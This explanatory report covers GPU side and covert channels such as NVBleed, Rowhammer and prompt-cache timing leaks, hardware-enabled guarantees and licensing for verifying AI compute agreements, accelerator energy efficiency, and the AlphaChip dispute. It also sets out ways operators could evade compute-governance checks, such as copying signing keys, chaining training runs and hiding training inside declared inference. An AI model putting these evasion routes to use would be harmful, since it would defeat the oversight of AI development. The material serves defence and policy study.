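Programs that never access each other's data may still compete for the same wires, caches or memory. When one program is busy, the other slows down slightly, and the pattern of delays can reveal what the first is doing. This is a side channel. Two programs can also create such delays on purpose to pass information secretly, which is a covert channel.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) built a covert channel over NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs in a server. It carried over 70,000 bits a second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, a 256-bit secret key would take about 4 milliseconds to send, but the 140 gigabytes of weights in a large Llama model would take about six months. The channel therefore endangers keys and short messages, but is too slow to be a practical way to steal a large model.

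Delays on NVLink also revealed which of 18 scientific and AI applications a victim was running. On Google Cloud, the leak crossed from one virtual machine to another, and the attack identified which 3D character a victim was drawing in the program Blender, with an F1 score above 88%. An F1 score is high only when an attack finds most of the right answers and makes few false matches.

Stricter separation doesn't always remove these leaks. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates a leak between MIG partitions on systems that closely integrate the CPU and GPU, and describes an earlier attack, MIGraine, that also crossed partitions. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a leak between two physically separate GPUs, which occurs because both use the main memory of the same server.

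Software that serves language models can leak data in a similar way. To save time, some services keep the intermediate results for one user's prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. A faster reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with that opening. Hardware partitions don't prevent this, because the users share a model as well as a chip.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

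Researchers got all these results on their own machines or in cloud accounts they controlled. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a criminal or a government using GPU Rowhammer, leftover GPU memory or GPU timing to attack a real victim. Attackers have, however, exploited the management-controller flaw that Eclypsium disclosed in 2025, which suggests they have easier ways into a server.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against the use of some attacks than others. GPUThor caused many errors and crashes that an alert operator could notice, but a program that reads leftover memory leaves almost no trace, so a victim would probably never know.

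The attacker usually also has to run their own code on the same GPU or server as the victim. Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot can't do this, although they could still measure how quickly it replies. The risk is greatest where strangers can run any program they like, such as on a shared university cluster or a cheap rented GPU.

### Defences and what they cost

Error correction is the simplest defence against Rowhammer. On the A6000 it uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed AI programs by 3–10%. These drawbacks may explain why two cloud companies in the GPUBreach study rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with error correction off by default. On Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips, it switches on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation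 GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

ECC also turns some otherwise unnoticed memory errors into outages. An uncorrectable error on the A6000 stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour, which would make a cloud machine unavailable for roughly 5.5 hours a day if each repair took about 20 minutes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gave a lower rate of one every two hours, based on a single memory bank. The A100 and later server GPUs can limit the damage to the program that triggered the error, so one customer can't as easily shut out the others.

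In August 2026, Nvidia recommended turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that pools research computers. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host, but GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple flip both got past one, so it is safer to assume that an IOMMU only limits the attack. Monitoring takes few resources, but the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple flip may look like an ordinary corrected error.

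Clearing memory between programs stops leftover data from leaking. AMD responded to LeftoverLocals with a mode that does this and also prevents programs from running side by side. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* says the mode is off by default and slows the GPU more when it keeps more programs from running together, but gives no figure. Clearing memory should slow the GPU less than keeping programs from running together does. Neither measure prevents Rowhammer or timing leaks through other parts of the server.

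Partitions put each customer's data in separate memory banks, so one customer can't use Rowhammer to flip bits directly in another's data. But an A100 split seven ways gives each customer an eighth of the memory and leaves the last eighth unused. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether GPUBreach's attack on page tables would work inside a partition, or under confidential computing. Partitions also make timing attacks harder to detect, because the GPU's activity counters cover only one partition at a time. *PAGE404* suggests monitoring from the host instead.

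Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers off the chip, but for someone who needs only a seventh of an H100, it raises the cost from about $350 to $2,440 for a 30-day month. The customer may still share NVLink and the server's main memory with others. Closing those leaks requires renting the entire server, usually with eight GPUs, for about $19,500 a month. A hospital with patient records may find that worthwhile if it can keep all eight GPUs busy. A class working with public data can reasonably share. Even on an exclusive server, the hospital has to be careful about which programs it runs, because one malicious program can carry out the GPUBreach attack without any other customers present.

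## Chips that report or limit their own use

A government that licenses a chip sale wants to know what the buyer does with the chips. Attestation can show which software an accelerator is running, and a location ping shows roughly where it is. Neither proves that the operator hasn't combined the accelerators in a permitted building to train a larger model than the licence allows. The operator could open its records to inspectors, but that might reveal trade secrets. In theory, software alone could prove compliance without revealing them, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

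Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to use hardware to prove that a chip's owner has kept to agreed rules. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes two additions to an accelerator. The first is a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against the rules. The second is a secure enclosure that surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor and reveals or responds to tampering. The guarantee processor can sign a statement that the owner kept to the rules, and it can block work that breaks them.

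### One training run, from signed rules to a count

Suppose five governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. The steps below follow *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the study.

1. The governments sign the rule. Each guarantee processor holds their five public keys and accepts new firmware only if, say, four of them have signed it. No government can change the rule alone, but any two can block a change.
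2. The developer declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data and gives the key only to the declared partners, so an undeclared accelerator can't read the traffic.
3. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again to erase old data, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
4. During training, each guarantee processor estimates its accelerator's operations from performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. It attaches a log to all outgoing data, with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed. The receiver merges this log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each accelerator.
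5. When the developer exports the model, a guarantee processor adds up the entries and signs the result. The signed statement can say only that the total is below 10²⁶, without revealing the exact number.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, the total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

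A developer could cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor records a hash of all outside data and requires either an auditor's approval or a long delay. With a three-month delay, a developer that chained ten runs of 10²⁶ operations would wait 27 months in total. Honest developers would face the same delay with any new data that no auditor had approved.

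The signed total is accurate only if the local measurements are. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a guarantee processor placed on the path data must take into and out of the accelerator. It can check or stop the data without relying on the accelerator's own circuits. An interlock closer to the accelerator can monitor more data but has to work faster. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for its NVLink traffic and 0.5% for its traffic to the wider network.

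The network card is the easiest place to add an interlock, and a company other than the GPU maker could make the card. But data that GPUs exchange over NVLink bypasses the card, so the interlock would also have to read the GPUs' memory to check the work they do that way.

| Version | Cost | Security | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | No new hardware, but the chipmaker must write and sign the update | Depends on the chip's existing protections, which a physical attack may defeat | Shortest |
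| Interlock in the network card | $10–100 million to develop, including an enclosure, plus new cards | Doesn't rely on the accelerator's circuits, but needs an enclosure to stop the owner bypassing it | 2–4 years if it fits existing systems easily |
| Fully integrated | A redesign of every leading accelerator | Strongest, because signals stay inside the chip | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last estimate allows 1–4 years from when manufacturers begin work to change the designs, and 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the interlock's separate parts add up to roughly 40–90 person-years of development work, which is small for the chip industry.

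They give no price per accelerator, but their rough guess is that data centres might accept a 1–2% increase in total cost, or 5% if regulations required the device. On a $400,000 server, 1–2% would be $4,000 to $8,000.

### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector whether somebody has opened it. Operators could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, although attackers have reportedly defeated some older seals. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, because a cheat would have to open many enclosures without an inspector noticing even once.

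A rule about future use needs more protection than seals, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break them and keep using the chip. A tamper-responding enclosure contains sensors, such as a wire mesh whose electrical properties change when somebody cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator, for example by changing thousands of tiny one-time switches in its circuits.

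Another design needs no battery because it derives the secret key from the physical properties of the mesh. Cutting the mesh destroys the key. But reading the mesh can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. An accelerator is harder to enclose securely. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the enclosure, and any opening may help an attacker.

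Repairs are another problem because they require opening the enclosure. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure holding eight would have a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and one holding a rack of 72 would have a 98% chance. Operators could instead include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place.

BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes physical tests of a destructive response to tampering, using small commercial explosives on a P100, an older Nvidia accelerator. Some arrangements of the explosives destroyed the chip, and others left it intact. The tests didn't include a sensor to detect tampering, and a commercial product would have to meet rules on storing and shipping explosives.

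### Simpler limits

Under "offline licensing", a chip can run for a set time or number of operations before its owner needs a new licence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) credits RAND, an American research organisation, with the most thorough study of this idea. In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

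*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences with a fixed budget of operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. If each licence covered that amount, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,500 licences, while a hospital with eight GPUs would need eight. The licensing office could question large requests without examining anyone's work, but it could miss a group of companies that pooled their chips.

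Licences can reach offline sites by any channel, including by hand. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten that period but leave a user such as a hospital more exposed to a late renewal.

Limits on connecting chips are meant to prevent large training runs while allowing inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to anything else. Training a 70-billion-weight model can involve exchanging 140 gigabytes of weight adjustments at a time. That would take 140 seconds over a link of 1 gigabyte a second, compared with about 0.16 seconds over an H100's NVLink. A written answer is a few kilobytes, so the slow link would hardly delay it. New training methods that exchange data less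 often would make this limit less effective.

Any of these limits can be combined with approval by several parties. The agreement could require more signatures to replace the firmware completely than to change a threshold slightly.

Two other proposals would change the accelerator itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the die, each able to stop an essential part of the chip. Each block would use under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.1% of the transistors in Nvidia's Rubin.

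*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. In a simulation of an A100, performance fell by up to 80% when parts of the on-chip memory were restricted to an eighth of normal. Adding delays mainly slowed answer generation, while reducing memory size mainly slowed prompt processing. The mechanism doesn't determine when to slow the chip, so it would still need a trustworthy trigger.

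### Treaties and sales to less trusted buyers

Governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. FlexHEGs could let them check this without seeing each other's models. But the signed totals would cover only chips with guarantee processors, so governments would also have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of other powerful chips.

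*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would reward participating countries with access to chips. Only countries with internationally certified AI regulation could import the most advanced accelerators. On-chip limits would be added later.

Such chips may be useful sooner in export licensing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many buyers in restricted countries would like to prove that they are meeting their licence terms. A Malaysian data centre, for example, might prove that its Chinese customers never used more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, the threshold in the November 2026 rule. It might also show that a customer exempt from that rule ran a recommender system rather than training a language model. BIS would first have to accept such evidence.

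FlexHEGs can't reveal a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws, which looks the same to the chip whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Prototypes by late 2026

Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar approach on an Nvidia H200, and its recordings include training hidden inside declared inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy a cluster's network traffic for later checks, but the device is still a schematic design.

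Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG on a leading accelerator. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version in less than two years, and that period has passed. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic.

Companies are adopting simpler checks first. In December 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

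### Objections and replies

The most serious technical objection is that nobody has secured a high-performance chip well enough for a treaty between rivals. Petrie and Aarne accept that a government could probably break the best current enclosures, but reply that altering many devices without detection would be much harder. Random inspections are good at finding tampering that affects many chips, but only if it leaves marks. An attacker who copied a signing key without visibly damaging the seals could use it to sign false statements.

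A government might also use the disabling function to pressure another country, or a hacker might use it to stop thousands of machines at once. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several states to approve each rule, and would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. But if licence renewals also needed several signatures, a few governments could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

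One remedy is to guarantee owners a basic level of use that no later rule can take away, but then nobody could fix a security flaw in that permanent part without the owners' cooperation. A more convincing answer is to build chips that report their use but cannot limit it. A hacker would then have no off-switch to take over, although governments could still punish owners who refused to share the reports.

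Millions of existing accelerators have no guarantee processor. New network cards or firmware could add weaker checks to some of them. Older chips also matter less to leading developers as they install newer ones. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most compute-intensive AI.

Rival governments may also distrust the manufacturer, as China's suspicions about the H20 showed. Proponents would publish the guarantee processor's design and let each side examine random samples. Davidad's *flexHEG* also says the system doesn't enable covert surveillance. The processor's small size makes inspection more practical. At the speed of Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre test, one microscope could image a 4-square-millimetre processor in about six days, compared with 3.4 years for a large accelerator. Inspectors would still have to rule out look-alike cells and any hidden route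 for data around the interlock.

### Security gaps in the RAND-affiliated review

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed six ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor network traffic (including flexHEGs), and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The review lists several unsolved problems with the technical methods:

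- Inspectors need a reliable way to match a scanned chip to its published design.
- Chipmakers need open, well-tested designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and then have to adopt them.
- Verifiers must be able to identify what code ran, even if the developer disguised it, and to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only its declared work.
- They also need to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool spot checks.
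- Somebody has to build suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, as well as small computing clusters that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on these problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with much less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people are willing to lie.

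The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that finding checks both countries could accept would take more research and testing. They also discuss how to develop the technology in a way both sides can trust.

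## More work from less energy and memory

When chips, memory and electricity are all scarce, a user can gain as much by getting more work out of an accelerator as by buying another. Accelerators use much of their energy to move data, so many of the best savings come from moving less data or moving it a shorter distance.

### Where the energy goes

Engineers measure the energy of a single step in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Horowitz (2014) gave much-cited figures for the 45-nanometre generation of chips in *1.1 Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares them with newer figures.

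| Step | 45 nm generation | Newer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One floating-point operation | 0.4–3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ (32-bit, 7 nm) |
| Fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory | 1,300–2,600 pJ | About 1,300 pJ (DDR5) |
| Fetching 64 bits from HBM | – | 250–450 pJ |

A fetch from HBM therefore takes roughly 190 to 340 times as much energy as a 32-bit operation. Each fetch brings in two 32-bit numbers, so the ratio per number is about half that.

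Moving data takes a lot of energy because a chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and longer wires need more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 pJ and sending one bit across a chip at 0.6 pJ. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip would then take 9.6 pJ, 64 times as much as calculating with it.

These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The same 2023 table lists about 5 pJ per bit for a read from ordinary memory, while the DDR5 figure above is equivalent to 20 pJ per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip that runs reasoning models, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. In its model, opening a row of memory and crossing to the logic die account for only 0.43 pJ of that. The rest is used to move the bit across the memory die and down through the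 stack.

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Reading all the weights from HBM3e takes about 1.9 joules. Using each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, takes about 0.02 joules at 0.15 pJ per operation. For a single user, fetching the weights therefore takes about 90 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Reading HBM at full speed takes about 130 watts on an H200, less than a fifth of the chip's 700-watt rating. Caches, internal wiring and idle circuits also draw power. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that whole GPU and TPU systems use 10–100 pJ per operation, compared with 0.1–5 pJ for the logic that does one multiply-add. Cooling and power conversion add another 10–50% to the total.

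### The limit set by memory speed

To write one token, a model in which every weight takes part has to read all its weights. For a single stream of text, this sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so the limit is 4,800 ÷ 70, or about 69 tokens a second. At 4 bits the model takes up 35 gigabytes and the limit is about 137.

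In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single reading of the large model's weights can produce several tokens instead of one. In 2023, Google researchers reported that this made generation two to three times faster. The gain depends on how often the small model's predictions are right.

Batching lets many users share each reading of the weights, but each conversation adds its own key-value cache. Patel and Singh put this cache at 43 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens adds about 1.3 gigabytes. The table shows the resulting limits on one H200.

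| Conversations at once | 8-bit weights: tokens per second each | 8-bit weights: total | 4-bit weights: tokens per second each | 4-bit weights: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 132 | 132 |
| 10 | 58 | 575 | 99 | 991 |
| 50 | 35 | 1,750 | 47 | 2,350 |

With 50 conversations and 8-bit weights, each user gets about half the speed, but the chip produces 26 times as many tokens. The energy spent reading HBM falls from about 2 joules per token to less than 0.1. Halving the size of the weights nearly doubles the speed for one user but raises total output for 50 users by only a third, because the caches stay the same size.

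The operator can't add many more users at 8 bits, because the H200 holds 141 gigabytes and the weights leave room for only about 52 such caches. At that point the arithmetic units run at only about an eighth of their top speed.

### Lower-precision numbers

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so low-precision formats add a shared scale for each small group of weights. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. In the single-user example, this lowers the limit from 137 tokens a second to about 122. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it can store weights at 4 bits and convert them after loading them from memory. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips can also do the arithmetic at 4 bits.

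Rounding the weights can make a model less accurate. In 2024, engineers at the software company Neural Magic ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models and found practically no loss of accuracy with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1–3% with 8-bit integers. Storing only the weights at 4 bits did about as well as using 8-bit integers throughout. An average over standard tests can hide a larger loss on an unusual task, so a hospital would still need to test a compressed model on its own cases.

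Training is more sensitive to rounding because small errors can build up over many steps. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and reported that, in smaller tests, the method's training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model mostly at 4 bits, and it scored 62.58% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit version. Nvidia sells the chips that benefit from this result, and one model of that size is limited evidence about much larger ones.

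Some specialised models may tolerate even fewer bits. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a chip for robot-control models that refine each movement in several steps. The chip would use 2-bit weights for the first step and 4-bit weights for the last. With four steps, this would use 31% of the energy needed with 8-bit weights throughout. Reading memory would still account for 51% of that reduced energy use.

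### Reusing numbers and skipping zeros

A systolic array, such as the grid of multiply-add units in a TPU, saves energy by passing each number from unit to unit. Fetching an 8-bit number from HBM3e takes about 28 pJ, but in a grid 256 units wide, one fetch can serve 256 calculations, or about 0.1 pJ per calculation. Google reported in 2017 that its first TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPUs and GPUs of its time. Part of that gain came from using 8-bit numbers, and GPUs have since added tensor cores that reuse data in a similar way. The grid saves little energy when the chip is generating a reply for only one user, because it then needs each weight only once per token.

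Sparsity means leaving out calculations that involve zeros. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have supported a form in which two of every four weights are zero. This doubles the chip's rated arithmetic speed but doesn't halve the memory needed, because the chip also has to store the position of each remaining weight. Four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, a saving of 37.5%. With 4-bit weights the saving is only 25%, so the benefits of sparsity and low precision don't simply multiply.

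Mixture-of-experts models skip whole sections of the network for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them per token. At 8 bits per weight, the chips read 37 gigabytes per token, but all 671 gigabytes still have to be in memory. The design therefore saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the amount of HBM needed. Batching also helps less when batches are small, because different users' tokens need different sections.

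### Bringing memory closer

Some chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the logic die. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, lists this among the main ways specialised chips reduce trips to external memory. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than HBM. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, fits 44 gigabytes of SRAM on a wafer-sized processor, so a 70-gigabyte model needs two processors. The first chip from Groq, another American company, holds 230 megabytes, so the same model needs at least 305 chips.

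Both designs are in commercial use. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.

HBM itself could also change. The RPU proposal includes a small stack that holds only 768 megabytes and uses 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half as much as HBM3e. The stack could be read in full in 3 milliseconds, while an H200 needs 29 to read all of its memory. A model spread over 92 such stacks could therefore answer a single user much faster. Each gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much, and the stack has only been simulated.

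Another approach puts simple processors inside the memory chips. Samsung said in 2021 that its version more than doubled a system's performance and cut energy use by over 70%, but no leading accelerator appears to depend on this approach in 2026. Opening and reading the memory cells also still takes energy. In *Sangam* (2025), a proposed design for language models, calculation and communication use only about 5–20% of the energy, and data access uses the rest.

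Analogue chips calculate with physical quantities such as voltage. The Z1, an experimental chip described in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), combines analogue arithmetic with random noise to draw samples. One update takes about a thousandth of the energy needed to read or write a value, so a program that often reads its results would lose most of the energy savings.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes building a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. It calculates that fetching a 7-billion-weight model from LPDDR5, the memory in many phones and laptops, takes 2.24 joules per token. Fixed weights would avoid that fetch, but each new model would need a new chip.

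Optical links save energy over longer distances, between chips and between racks. Google uses optical switches to connect its TPUs and reported in 2023 that they used less than 3% of a system's power. Nvidia has put optical parts inside the packages of its newest network switches and says this makes the links 3.5 times as power-efficient. Neither change shortens the distance data travels from HBM to the logic die.

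### The trend in performance per watt

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs had doubled every three years, an increase of about 26% a year.

Recent gains in energy efficiency depend heavily on the number format. At 16 bits, the H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt. The B200 does about 1.9 trillion at its maximum power of 1,200 watts, only a third more. At 4 bits, the B200 does about 7.5 trillion, almost three times the H100's rate in its fastest floating-point format, 8 bits. A user who can't lower a model's precision therefore gains much less efficiency from the new chip.

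American export rules don't count this gain, because the B200's total processing performance (TPP) is the same at 4 bits as at 16.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of the AI chips sold also rose, by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. All these figures use the chips' rated speeds, which real jobs rarely reach. According to the 2025 survey, performance per watt also varies with batch size, text length and the power that the rest of the system draws.

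The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen much faster, by at least ten times a year, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If hardware improves 1.4 times a year, the other factor of seven must come from smaller models, better software and fuller use of the chips.

### The dispute over Google's layout method

Designers also hope AI can help them lay out more efficient chips. One stage of layout is macro placement, which means deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. A good layout shortens the wires between them. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their program, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones. It places blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout and learns which choices raise the score.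 The score is a quick estimate based on wire length and crowding, because planning all the wiring takes too long.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list AlphaChip layouts that Google has used in products, including 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. They also describe a blind test from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 times and lost 4, and beat another 15 times and lost once. The rest were ties.

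Researchers at the University of California San Diego could not reproduce the advantage. Goldie and colleagues objected that this test had skipped pre-training (practice on earlier designs), used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early and relied on older manufacturing processes. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) later revised their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, to answer these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained model, collected experience with ten times as many programs, doubled the training and added 7-nanometre designs.

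Simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and keeps fewer bad ones as it runs, still did better overall with far less computing. AlphaChip's final wiring was 9% to 44% longer than a commercial program's on three public designs, but it was slightly shorter than annealing's on one design and a human expert's on another.

Many people in the dispute have a stake in it. Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip. Igor Markov, who wrote the critical review *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the AlphaChip paper in 2024 with an addendum.

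The San Diego results are stronger evidence about the version outsiders can use, because anyone with the right software licences can repeat them. Google's version may still work better on TPUs, since Google can train it on similar private designs. Its use in products shows that the layouts are good enough for expensive chips, but not that they beat today's best alternatives. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing its results on public designs.

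Later researchers have also found weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its attempts, and *DiversePlace* (2026) describes the early methods as slow and often hard to scale. *See it to Place it* (2026) instead uses Google's Gemini model to guide another placement program. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, says in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that it has extended AlphaChip for its own chips. Nobody appears to have published how much electricity AlphaChip saves in a finished accelerator.

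### Fewer chips, less HBM and older factories

Efficiency helps a user whose needs stay the same. A hospital running a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight needs 140 gigabytes for the weights, which takes two H100s. At 4 bits, one H100 is enough, with about 40 gigabytes to spare. At the November 2026 median rent, using one H100 instead of two lowers the bill for a 30-day month from about $4,900 to about $2,400.

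Rising rents can cancel the savings from using fewer GPU hours. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for H100-generation accelerators rose by 19%, so a hospital that halved its GPU hours would still have cut its bill by about 40%. The median rent for newer models rose to 2.6 times its starting level over the same period, so a hospital that halved its hours on those chips would have paid almost 30% more.

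Smaller weights also reduce the HBM needed for each copy of a model, which helps while HBM is scarce. Chips that use only SRAM need no HBM, but they need more silicon for the same model, so they may add to the demand for advanced logic, which is also scarce.

Older factories could supply some of that silicon. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip with a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind TSMC's N3. An older process makes arithmetic less efficient, but this matters less when fetching data uses most of the energy. The proposed robot-control chip would use a 7-nanometre process and measure only 19 square millimetres, and connections to memory would take up 76% of that area. These chips suit running a finished model, but a developer training a leading model still needs the newest processes, because training keeps the arithmetic units much busier.

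More efficient machines can also be harder for a small site to install. The IEA expects that in 2027 a single advanced rack will draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A university that can afford such a rack may still be unable to power or cool it.

### Cheaper compute and rising demand

A rebound effect occurs when an efficiency gain lowers the cost of something and people use more of it. If the rebound is large enough, total energy use rises despite the gain. AI's electricity use fits this pattern. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than a year earlier, even as the energy per task fell by at least a factor of ten. The amount of work, measured in the same kind of task as before, must then have grown about 15 times.

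Part of that growth came from more demanding tasks rather than more users. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If simple AI replies replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption.

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double today's level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The IEA had earlier projected a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused centres tripling. If chips' energy efficiency also kept improving by 40% a year, three times the electricity would support about 16 times as much computing. The real figure would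 be lower because data centres keep older chips running.

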